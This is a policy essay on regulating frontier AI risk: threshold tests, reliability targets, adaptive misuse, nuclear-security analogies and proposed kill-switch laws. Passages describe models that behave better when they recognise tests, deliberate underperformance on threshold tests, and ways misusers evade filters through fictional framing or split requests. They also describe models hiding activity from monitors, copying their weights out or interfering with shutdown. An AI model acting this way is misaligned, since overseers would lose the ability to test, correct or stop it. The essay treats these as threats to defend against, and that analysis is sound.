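Frontier developers already set their own thresholds. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 of them signed commitments at a summit in Seoul and later published the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. These thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it would cause. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on numerical risk tolerance because it had not stated one, such as a maximum percentage chance of a given number of deaths.

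Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on a test. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Anyone with the test could check this without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Two models from April 2026 had already met this threshold, one completing the attack in two attempts out of ten and the other in six. A regulator can use the test to tell when stronger safeguards are due, but not whether those safeguards are good enough.

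Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set a maximum failure rate in regulation, along with the range of conditions in which it applies. A statistical tool would test the system and certify it if the upper limit of its estimated failure rate did not exceed that maximum. Having a public authority set the rate would answer the objection that SB 53 lets developers decide how safe to be. It would also make officials state openly how much risk they accept.

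The scheme's weakness is in the testing. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a car's automatic braking system and the aviation target of one in a billion. Under their formula for sampling error, achieving that precision at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, or 73,000 years at a million samples a second. They cite a study in which the tool's estimates were within 1% of the true values, but an error of a thousandth of a percentage point would be 10,000 times larger than the target. The method also deliberately excludes malicious attacks. It might suit a target of one in 1,000 for a medical image classifier, but not a limit on AI-assisted terrorism.

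A law could instead cap the total risk, for example by allowing each developer at most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a million deaths. At $10 million per life, that would still be an expected loss of $100 million a year. No regulator could verify compliance, so the cap would favor developers whose consultants chose assumptions that made the risk look low. The American nuclear regulator uses its core-damage figure to guide decisions but does not require each plant to prove it meets the figure. An AI regulator could do the same, and require developers to publish their own estimates and the assumptions behind them.

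### Which failures suit a target

| Target | Evidence needed at 95% confidence, with no failures | Can a developer show it? |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency shutdown fails at most once in 100 attempts | 300 tests | Yes |
| A filter misses at most one in 10,000 known attacks | 30,000 tests | Yes, for the kinds of attack tested |
| A model answers harmfully at most once in 100 million queries | 300 million tests | Only with an excellent grader and realistic queries |
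| A developer causes a catastrophe at most once in 100,000 years | 300,000 years | No |

A binding target works best for a specific safeguard that engineers can test repeatedly under realistic conditions, and whose failure is easy to recognise. Shutdowns, access controls and alarms often qualify. The regulator should fix the number of tests in advance, so that a developer can't keep testing until it gets a lucky run. It could still allow an occasional failure by requiring more tests, since one failure in about 474 tests supports a claimed failure rate below 1 in 100 as well as no failures in 300 does. A major change to the safeguard should trigger new tests.

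Reliability targets are poorly suited to deception, new kinds of misuse and catastrophes with several causes. How often these failures occur depends on what attackers try next, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. For these failures, a regulator would do better to specify events, such as a stolen password or an AI agent running uncontrolled on the internet, as a design basis and require the developer to show that it can handle them.

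## Adjusting the duties for hazards that respond to safeguards

An adaptive hazard changes its behaviour in response to the safeguards set against it. For example, a criminal who fails to get dangerous help from an AI model in one way may try another, whereas a solar storm is just as strong whether or not a power company has protected its transformers. A safeguard against an adaptive hazard can therefore appear very effective in past data but do little once a developer installs it.

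Suppose there are two ways to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack. Route A, which disguises the request as fiction, accounts for 90% of past attempts. Route B, which splits the request into innocent-looking questions, accounts for the other 10%. Attempts by either route succeed half the time. The developer has the resources to cut the success rate either to 5% on route A alone or to 20% on both routes.

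| Safeguards | Success rate if the mix of routes stays the same | Success rate if everyone takes the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Strong on A, none on B | 9.5% | 50% |
| Moderate on both | 20% | 20% |

If nobody changes route, guarding only A is the better choice. It lets through 9.5% of attempts (90% × 5% + 10% × 50%), about half as many as guarding both routes. If everyone moves to B, guarding only A achieves nothing and lets through more than twice as many attempts as guarding both.

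Real misusers will fall somewhere in between. Guarding only route A remains better until about 26% of the people who would have used it switch to route B, which brings B's share of all attempts to a third. The developer's records can't show how many will switch, because they date from before the safeguard existed.

Attackers blocked by a safeguard do not always switch to another method. American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings of American aircraft fell from around 30 in 1972 to a handful in 1973. An agreement with Cuba on punishing or returning hijackers also helped, but most would-be hijackers evidently did not find another way to get a gun onto a plane. Someone misusing an AI model can try a new wording in seconds, so developers should expect much more switching.

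### Chance and strategy

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) distinguish probabilistic risk, which comes from chance, from strategic risk, which comes from an opponent. They work out how to divide a limited budget among several sites when each extra dollar spent at a site reduces damage by the same amount. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect if the risk is probabilistic, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the risk is strategic.

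An invented example shows how much the best way to divide a protection budget can differ between a storm and an attacker. Three towns could suffer damage of $100 million, $60 million and $40 million. The government has $30 million to spend on protection, and each $1 million spent prevents $2 million of damage. If a storm comes, it has a 10% chance of hitting the first town, 60% the second and 30% the third. An attacker will choose whichever town would suffer most.

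| Spending | Average damage from a storm | Damage from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All on the second town | $22 million | $100 million |
| In proportion to possible damage | $41 million | $70 million |
| $25 million on the first town, $5 million on the second | $47 million | $50 million |

Dividing the money in proportion to possible damage isn't the best policy against either hazard, though it looks fair. Golany and colleagues likewise find that neither of their solutions matches the common practice of proportional spending.

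The attacker in this example is unusually well informed and wants only to do as much damage as possible. A thief who wants easy money may ignore the most damaging target. In general, an AI developer should look for its weakest safeguard as well as its most frequent problem.

### When a risk estimate changes the risk

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security was using to compare terrorist threats:

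risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Anterola and colleagues' estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime have nearly the same form, but they use the number of attempts instead of the chance of an attack. Brown and Cox accept such calculations for machines and natural disasters. They object to using them for terrorism because terrorists can study the defender before deciding what to do.

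If experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely and terrorists learn the ranking, they might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready, and the bottom two, because those look too difficult. The third attack would then become the most likely. A less confident group might instead copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, so the ranking would prove accurate even if the experts had ordered it at random.

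Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an unguarded target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which reduces them to 200,000 at either. The table gives the resulting expected deaths.

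| What the attacker can find out in advance | Guard B heavily | Guard both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful, so it chooses B | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis is right to predict attack B and recommend guarding against it only if the attacker can't learn much. An attacker that can discover that B would fail will turn to A, which the defender has left open.

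When a defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox advise choosing the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Here that means guarding both targets. Because this rule compares expected losses, it counts making a catastrophe less likely as a benefit of a policy, unlike maximin.

Past success rates can also mislead. Brown and Cox invent the following record of attacks.

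| Attackers | Plan A succeeded | Plan B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Plan B works about twice as often as plan A for both groups of attackers. Plan A has succeeded four times as often overall only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the totals will guard against plan A, and if that pushes attackers towards plan B, each group could succeed about twice as often as before. An AI developer could make the same mistake with its records of misuse if its most skilled users happened to favour one method.

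Brown and Cox were criticising work by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the formula as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a storm. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that another method would work on real problems.

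Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts can't account for facts only the terrorists have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also describe a military system for predicting political crises, whose targets were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. A simple model that assumes the recent past will continue would miss the start of every new conflict, yet the system's evaluators found that such a model could nearly reach both targets.

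Brown and Cox have the stronger argument about the formula, but they are too dismissive of expert judgement. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts predict political events slightly worse than random guessing, but his later forecasting tournaments identified people who do much better. Their invented examples also don't show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016) is more moderate. It recommends using risk assessment in nuclear security to explore possible attacks systematically, with experts ranking them and describing how an adversary might adapt. An AI regulator could use probabilities in the same way, to search for routes to a catastrophe and compare them, without leaving a route open just because few people have used it so far.

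### Four ways an AI hazard can change

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) observes that most AI risks involve an adversary, either a person misusing a model or an AI agent taking unwanted actions. It adds that a new model every few months can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. Testing creates two more problems, and each of the four needs a different remedy.

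Misusers blocked by a safeguard may rephrase the request, split it across several accounts or go to another company. If one developer blocks a hacker who then gets the same help from a competitor, the first developer's records improve but the public is no safer. A duty that covers every frontier developer reduces this problem, but it leaves out models below the legal threshold.

**Frontier models often recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do.** Suppose a model would do something dangerous in one real task in 100, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing would be one in 1,000. It would have a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, compared with 5% if it couldn't recognise any. The rule of three is only valid when tests resemble real use, so a regulator can't rely on it here.

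**Firms optimise for the required test.** Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could get a misleading result less blatantly by training its model to refuse the prompts in a published benchmark. Anterola and colleagues propose using a simulated attack on a company network as the threshold for stronger safeguards. A developer that wanted to avoid those safeguards could train its model to do badly on that one network.

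Growth in model capabilities also makes fixed rules obsolete, even if nobody tries to get around a safeguard. A new model may be able to design a weapon that its predecessor could not. This would happen without any safeguards, so it isn't adaptation in the strict sense. If the share of attacks that get past a filter doubles every six months, a filter that misses 5% today will miss 20% in a year.

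Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for a firm to train its model for the test, but it doesn't address growth in the model's capabilities. Frequent testing helps regulators keep up with that growth, but a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well every time. A regulator therefore has to decide which problem it is trying to solve before choosing a duty.

### How American nuclear plants prepare for attackers

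AI Frontiers suggests that AI companies should learn from industries that move faster than nuclear power. That is good advice about reactor technology, but nuclear security has to deal with attackers who can change their plans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats them separately from earthquakes. For earthquakes, where a plant's defences don't affect how hard the ground shakes, NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) gives plants a method based on models of earthquake sources and of how the ground responds at each site.

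For attackers, the NRC uses a design-basis threat, a description of the enemy that a plant must be able to defeat. According to the NRC, plants must defend against it "with high assurance", a standard that does not state how often such an attack should occur. The rules have included design-basis threats since 1979. The version in NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, covers an enemy that can:

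- attack in one group or several, through one entrance or many;
- kill or be killed;
- receive active help from someone inside the plant;
- use a vehicle bomb on land or water;
- launch a cyberattack.

The NRC does not publish the number of attackers that plants must prepare for. It says officials chose the number by analysing the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones, and by studying terrorist training manuals. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number who carried out the September 11 attacks. The NRC replied that an official government report had counted four separate hijackings, although the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. Choosing a number from the data therefore required a judgement about what counts as one attack. The data also have the weakness that Brown and Cox describe,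 because a group that learned the number could bring more people.

The NRC deliberately set the design-basis threat below the worst case. It reasoned that there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine, so it considered tactics that potential enemies had used, discussed or trained for. About 820 comments asked for protection from aircraft, for example by "beamhenges", which are shields of steel beams and cables around the plants. The NRC refused because it considered stopping an air attack a job for the military and other federal agencies, but it required plants to prepare to limit the damage from one.

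An AI law could divide responsibility in the same way, requiring developers to defend their model weights against criminal gangs and dishonest employees while the government helps to stop foreign intelligence services. Each side might leave the hardest cases to the other, so the law would need to specify who prepares for them.

The NRC can also update its requirements without a new regulation each time. The public rule describes the enemy in general terms, and secret documents specify details such as weapons. After reviewing current threats, officials can change these documents as long as the changes stay within the public rule. An AI law could work the same way, with the legislature naming the kinds of attack that developers must withstand and an agency setting the details.

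### Mock attacks on the plants

The NRC tests these defences with mock attacks. Its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes inspectors who use earlier inspection reports and security plans to design commando-style raids on a plant's likely weak points. The attackers can study the plant's defences and decide whether to concentrate their force or split it. Unlike a fixed checklist, the test therefore adapts to the safeguard.

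Before 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran mock attacks at each nuclear plant about once every eight years. Operators often recruited the attackers from their own guards, other plants or the police, so their quality varied. The NRC later introduced a separate attacking force trained to its own standards. It began to test each plant every three years, and a 2005 law made mock attacks compulsory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. Operators know when an exercise is coming, partly because they need a second set of guards to protect the plant during it.

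The commissioners voted in April 2026 to hand much of this work to the operators. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading the attacks by 2028 and instead observe one that the operator runs. It will also stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that operators "know their facilities better than we do", so involving them would make the exercises more realistic. He also expects people to learn more if they aren't worrying about who won. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the revised security inspections need about half the previous resources, and the NRC keeps the power to approve the scenarios.

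Groom is probably right about realism, but an operator also has an interest in choosing an attack that its guards can beat. Letting the NRC pick the target, as the new system does, reduces this problem. The lack of a clear result is harder to justify. A plant that would lose half of all attacks has an even chance of winning a single exercise, so outsiders already learn little from each exercise, and they will learn less without a clear result.

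In June, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a wider revision that would replace many detailed security rules with performance standards. The NRC estimates this would save about $45 million to $52 million a year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that plants could replace their armed guards with local police. It adds that security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident.

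If sabotage could cause as much harm as Fukushima, about $190 billion, an increase of 1 in 4,200 in the yearly chance of such an attack would cancel out savings of $45 million a year. That increase would be too small to measure. Some of the savings come from harmless changes, such as simpler drug tests, which the NRC could keep without weakening the guards. AI regulators may face similar pressure to relax safeguards after a few quiet years, when it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards have deterred attackers or nobody has tried.

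### Which duties keep their value

The table sorts possible AI duties by how well they should hold up as people, firms and models change.

| Duty | How well it keeps its value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklists and published pass marks | Poorly | Misusers can work around a known list, and firms can train for a known test |
| Renewed and undisclosed tests | Fairly well | Testers can add new attacks, and firms can't train for the exact questions |
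| Varied layers of defence | Well | A trick that beats one layer may fail against a different kind |
| Rapid correction | Well | The developer has to notice a new attack but does not have to predict it |
| Recovery capacity | Very well | It limits the damage from many causes, including unexpected ones |

Some fixed rules last much longer than this ranking suggests. The best example is a rule that developers must encrypt model weights. It loses little when attackers read it, because cryptographers have tried since the nineteenth century to design ciphers that remain secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. A published list of forbidden words, by contrast, would lose most of its value immediately.

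How often a developer renews its safeguards also affects how many attacks get through. The filter whose miss rate doubles every six months will miss an average of about 11% of attacks if the developer restores the rate to 5% once a year, and 6% if it does so every three months. SB 53 requires large developers to review their plans at least once a year, which may be too slow for safeguards that misusers attack every day.

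Layers work much better if an attacker can't tell which one stopped an attempt. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past two independent filters, and a random variation on it has a 1 in 100 chance of beating each. If the attacker can see when the first filter fails and keep the wording that beat it, getting past both takes about 200 tries on average. If the attacker sees only a refusal and has to beat both filters at once, it takes about 10,000. The filters should also differ in kind, for the reason given earlier about software written by separate teams.

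Fixing weaknesses quickly limits how long misusers can exploit them. If misusers find a new way past the safeguards every 30 days and the developer takes 10 days to fix each one, the misusers have a working method a third of the time. If each fix takes one day, they have one about 3% of the time. But quick fixes don't help if a single success is enough, as it might be for someone who wants the design of a pathogen. They also fail if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can't change copies on other people's computers.

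Recovery capacity helps even when no one has guessed the attacker's plan. Brown and Cox recommend moving effort from guessing where terrorists will strike to finding investments that keep power, water and medical services running. A hospital that can work without its AI system is better prepared for cyberattacks, software faults and emergency shutdowns. Zhuang and Bier (2007) note that the "all-hazards" approach to emergencies also tends to favour response over prevention, but criticise it for ignoring how terrorists react. Attackers can also target the recovery system, as ransomware gangs do when they delete a company's backups before demanding money.

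A duty that loses its value over time can still matter more than one that keeps it. Recovery can restore a power grid but cannot bring back people killed in an epidemic, so a safeguard against biological weapons may be worth renewing indefinitely, even if it lasts only a few months each time. Promises of help can also weaken preparation. Brown and Cox argue that federal support for terrorism insurance gives the owners of infrastructure less reason to make it resilient. An AI law that paid for recovery from public funds could have the same effect.

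### Physical hazards can adapt too

Some AI failures do not adapt to safeguards, and losses from some physical hazards do change in response to them. A levee, for example, encourages people to build on the flood plain. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, but new building raises the damage a flood would do from $100 million to $600 million. The expected loss rises from $5 million to $6 million a year, even though floods are rarer. The same could happen with AI. If a model becomes more reliable, hospitals and power companies will hand it more work and keep fewer people who can do the work without it, so a rare failure will do more harm.

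Microbes adapt without any plan, because an antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Doctors have therefore treated tuberculosis with several drugs at once since the 1950s. This works for the same reason as varied layers of defence and has the same weakness, since a single mutation sometimes protects against several drugs.

Some AI failures are ordinary malfunctions. The system that saved energy by cutting power to water treatment plants was following a bad instruction, and it would not look for another way to cause harm once an engineer corrected it. For such failures, accident records are a reasonable guide, and a developer should fix the most frequent and damaging causes first. Spreading the money evenly would waste some of it, as in the first example, where moderate safeguards on both routes let through twice as many attempts.

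It therefore helps to know whether the frequency or severity of a failure depends on the safeguard. A regulator can sometimes find out by introducing the safeguard at some sites or for some users first. If misuse there falls by the expected amount and does not rise elsewhere, few misusers have switched routes. If it falls on one route and rises on another, the regulator learns how quickly misusers adapt. This method works for common, minor misuse, but there will be too few catastrophes to compare.

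### Secret tests and fairness to firms

Undisclosed tests are harder to train for, but they can be unfair. A company should be able to find out what the law requires before it spends millions on a model. Secrecy can also hide a bad test. Suppose a filter may miss at most five attacks in a secret test of 100. A filter that misses 5% of attacks on average will fail 38% of the time by chance, and its developer can't check whether the attacks were unusually hard. A filter that misses 2% on average will fail less than 2% of the time. Firms can therefore protect themselves by aiming well below the limit, but that costs money.

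The nuclear system avoids part of this problem because the NRC keeps the details secret from the public but shares them with the operators' cleared staff, who then know what kind of enemy to prepare for, though not how the mock attackers will enter. The NRC also opened the public part of the rule to consultation and received 919 comments. Some people still complained that it had not given fair notice of its position on air attacks, but the NRC rejected the complaint.

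An AI regulator could similarly publish the harm it is testing for, the test conditions and the pass mark, while keeping the questions secret. Publishing the pass mark does much less damage when firms don't know the questions. After the test, the regulator could show the developer what its model got wrong and let an independent expert who can see the questions hear any appeal.

The regulator should also publish old test questions that would not help anyone misuse a model, and share the rest with every developer the law covers. Otherwise a company that releases ten models a year would learn far more about the tests than a newcomer taking its first one. Using new questions each time costs more, but it lets the regulator compare a model's scores on old and new questions. If a model misses 1% of attacks in a published test and 10% in a new one of similar difficulty, its developer has probably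 trained it for the test.

Keeping safeguards secret from attackers raises a separate problem, because knowing about a defence can either deter them or help them choose a target. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, al-Qaeda considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target for the September 11 attacks, but decided against it partly because the plotters wrongly believed the airspace was protected.

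Brown and Cox see this kind of deterrence as a reason to reveal some information about defences. They say the defender's risk in their example of plans A and B is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker will sometimes learn that neither would work and give up. But by their figures, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% with no research to 72% with research on both, because the attacker attacks less often but succeeds every time. A developer should therefore publicise that it monitors for misuse and reports criminals to the police, but not which requests its filters tend to miss.

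## Requiring the ability to contain, shut down and recover

A developer that cannot predict how its model will fail can still prepare to limit the damage. A response duty requires it to notice a dangerous failure, stop it and get its customers working again. The AI Kill Switch Act would write such a duty into American law. As Anadolu Agency explains, developers would build the controls into their own systems, and the government could order them to use those controls. Despite the Act's name, officials would not have a single switch that turns off any AI system.

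### From the first alarm to normal service

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to hospitals and banks, and some copies start breaking into other companies' networks. To detect this, the developer needs records of what its agents do, software that flags unusual activity, and someone on duty to see the warnings. It also needs a phone number that outsiders can call at night, because a victim may notice first. Detection fails if the agents hide their activity, or if monitoring covers customers' use but not internal tests, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Delay increases the damage. If the number of compromised computers doubles every three hours, a developer that reacts after 12 hours faces eight times as many as one that reacts after three.

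The developer should name in advance the person who will decide how to respond, name a deputy, and write down how much evidence each measure requires. Otherwise, the engineers who see the attack may spend hours looking for an executive willing to cut off paying customers. Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that leading developers have named who decides whether to hold back a dangerous model. But their policies lack clear procedures for messier situations, such as a model that has copied itself to outside computers but can't improve itself.

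The developer can often restrict the model without turning it off. The Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists a range of measures.

| Measure | When it might be enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account or a pattern of use | One customer is misusing the model | The customer can open another account |
| Slow the model or give it less computing power | Staff need time to investigate odd behaviour | The attack continues more slowly |
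| Disable a capability, such as running code | The danger depends on that capability | Honest customers lose it too |
| Switch to a backup or an earlier version | Only the newest model is dangerous | The older version may share the flaw |
| Suspend or shut down the model | Smaller measures have failed or would take too long | Everyone who relies on the model loses it |

The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring the other measures, including slowing the model and falling back to an earlier version. This seems the wrong way round, because developers will need the gentler measures much more often. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rule is due within 90 days of the law's enactment, but the government's voluntary standards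 on how to shut a model down are not due for 180 days.

A full shutdown has to stop every copy of the model, including those that cloud companies run for their own customers and those that the developer's staff use. The developer needs an up-to-date list of where the model is running and an agreement with each cloud company. The shutdown controls shouldn't depend on the model. If engineers normally use it to manage their servers, they may be unable to finish the shutdown once it stops responding. A model might also interfere with the process, and the bill treats interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

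Investigators will want the model's weights and the records of what it did, but a careless shutdown can destroy some of this evidence, for example by wiping a server's memory. The bill would make developers preserve the weights and telemetry (automatic records of a system's activity) only after a government order. A company that shuts its model down voluntarily would have no such duty, and routine deletion could remove the logs before an order arrives. Congress could instead require developers to always keep the last 90 days of logs, although they would then store more of their customers' private data.

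To restore service, the developer has to find the cause of the incident, test a repair and return the model to a few customers before the rest. Recovery fails if the developer hurries and repeats the incident, or if its older version no longer works with customers' software. The developer therefore has to keep an earlier version ready to run, which ties up computing power it would rather use elsewhere.

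China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services divide the work into four phases: preparation, monitoring and warning, emergency handling, and review and improvement. Detection is part of monitoring, and most of the other steps are part of emergency handling. The review phase is the most useful addition. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to report to Congress after an emergency order, but would not require the developer to correct the cause. California's November proposal is closer to the Chinese model. According to UA.News, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown order and update its safety guidance.

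### What a shutdown cannot reach

A developer can turn off only the computers it controls, so a shutdown doesn't stop other people from running published weights they have downloaded. Weights can also leak. Meta shared its Llama model only with researchers who asked for it, but the weights were on the open internet a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*).

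The bills in Congress do little about this. An emergency order under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would normally cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would also bind anyone who knowingly joined the developer in breaking the order, but that group would not include a stranger running a downloaded copy. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a company that only published weights for download.

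Some harm also continues after the model stops. Turning it off does not remove malware from a victim's computers or take back instructions for making a pathogen.

Developers can make a model's weights harder to copy by limiting the speed of the connection. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. At 100 megabits a second, copying would take about 22 hours, giving staff a reasonable chance of noticing and stopping it. If a developer plans to release the weights openly, the last chance to intervene is before publication.

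When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, he wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Two years later, as Kuang reported, he asked state agencies how to require a kill switch. His change of mind is reasonable, because a switch that works on hosted models is much better than none. But legislators shouldn't present it as a way to stop every AI system.

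### The cost to people who depend on the model

The American government has already forced one sudden suspension. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of export-control restrictions, and restored it on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the two were the company's most advanced models.

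Suspending a widely used model can be expensive. If a day without the model costs 12.5 million people an hour of work each, and an hour is worth $40, the loss is $500 million a day. At that rate, a 19-day suspension would cost $9.5 billion, although the daily loss would fall as people found substitutes.

A sudden shutdown could also harm people, such as patients at a hospital that uses the model to check prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. A developer under an order would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. But a warning sent during an emergency may arrive too late to be useful. The developer should find out beforehand which customers cannot safely lose the model, so that it can move them to an older version first. It should not leave them connected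 to the dangerous model, because an attacker with a stolen hospital password would stay connected too.

### Ten false alarms for each real one

Suppose a true emergency happens on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A developer's monitor detects 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, we would expect:

real alarms: 1 × 99% ≈ 1

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.1% ≈ 10

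An alarm therefore has only about a 9% chance of being real, even though the monitor is right on 99.9% of days. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make real and false alarms about equally common. If ten developers each had a monitor like the original one, together the monitors would produce a false alarm about every 100 days.

A developer could shut the model down for a day after every alarm. At $500 million a day, the 11 alarms would cost $5.5 billion. It could instead slow the model and block suspicious accounts while staff investigate each alarm, and shut down only if they confirm the emergency. If each investigation costs $10 million, the 11 alarms cost $110 million and the one necessary shutdown costs $500 million, for a total of $610 million.

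The graduated policy responds more slowly to a real emergency. Suppose the delay lets through a tenth of the harm that an immediate shutdown would have prevented. In a $10 billion emergency, the delay costs about $1 billion, so the graduated policy is still much cheaper overall. But if the emergency would do more than about $50 billion of harm, the developer should shut down at once and accept the false alarms.

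The best first step therefore depends on what set off the alarm. If a bank's AI agent starts making strange payments, the developer can block that agent and investigate. If a model seems to be copying its own weights to an outside server, the developer should cut that connection immediately, because nobody can undo a successful copy. If the alarm was false, the developer can easily restore the connection.

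A second check can make a full shutdown less likely to be a mistake. If it rules out 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real ones, about nine in ten confirmed alarms will be real. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on the same logs.

Mengesha warns that false alarms also erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Staff who have lost ten days of service to false alarms may hesitate to act on the next one, even if it is real. They are more likely to tolerate ten brief slowdowns.

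### Who could order a shutdown

Most developers would want to stop their model in an obvious emergency, and a government order is unnecessary if they have already done so. Orders matter when a company refuses to act, hesitates, or disagrees with officials about the danger. California's proposed power is for companies that refuse, according to CalMatters. Here is how four proposals would handle these cases.

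| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | An incident has occurred, such as a loss of control | Ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours; ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgement is enough for a first order | Apply for a hearing within 10 days; go to court once there is a final order |
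| California's November proposal | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Go to court and seek a temporary injunction; the order takes effect meanwhile |
| Anthropic's reported draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | The government must convince the judge before any suspension |

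The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Before issuing a first order, the Secretary of Commerce would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. Renewing it would require new findings. The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users or purposes, for example to stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks without taking it away from hospitals.

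Anthropic's draft gives officials much less power. It covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls. The Commerce Department could not halt a model on its own authority, even after finding an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

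### The danger of overreach

An official who can shut down a model can use the threat of a shutdown to punish a company for political reasons. The Kill Switch Act has only weak safeguards against this. It requires orders to be proportionate, but they have no expiry date. A developer can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails automatically if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The developer can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, and a developer that disobeys while waiting could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill makes abuse easier by defining loss of control so broadly that it could include a chatbot misunderstanding a request.

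The FRONTIER Act is better in this respect, because its orders expire, the Secretary must publish final ones, and Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days. But until a final order followed, courts could review a first order only on constitutional grounds. An official's mistake could cost a company with revenue of $20 billion a year about $2.5 billion in 45 days. California's proposal is more sensible here, because it would let a developer go to court at once while the order remains in force. It would also limit officials to the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

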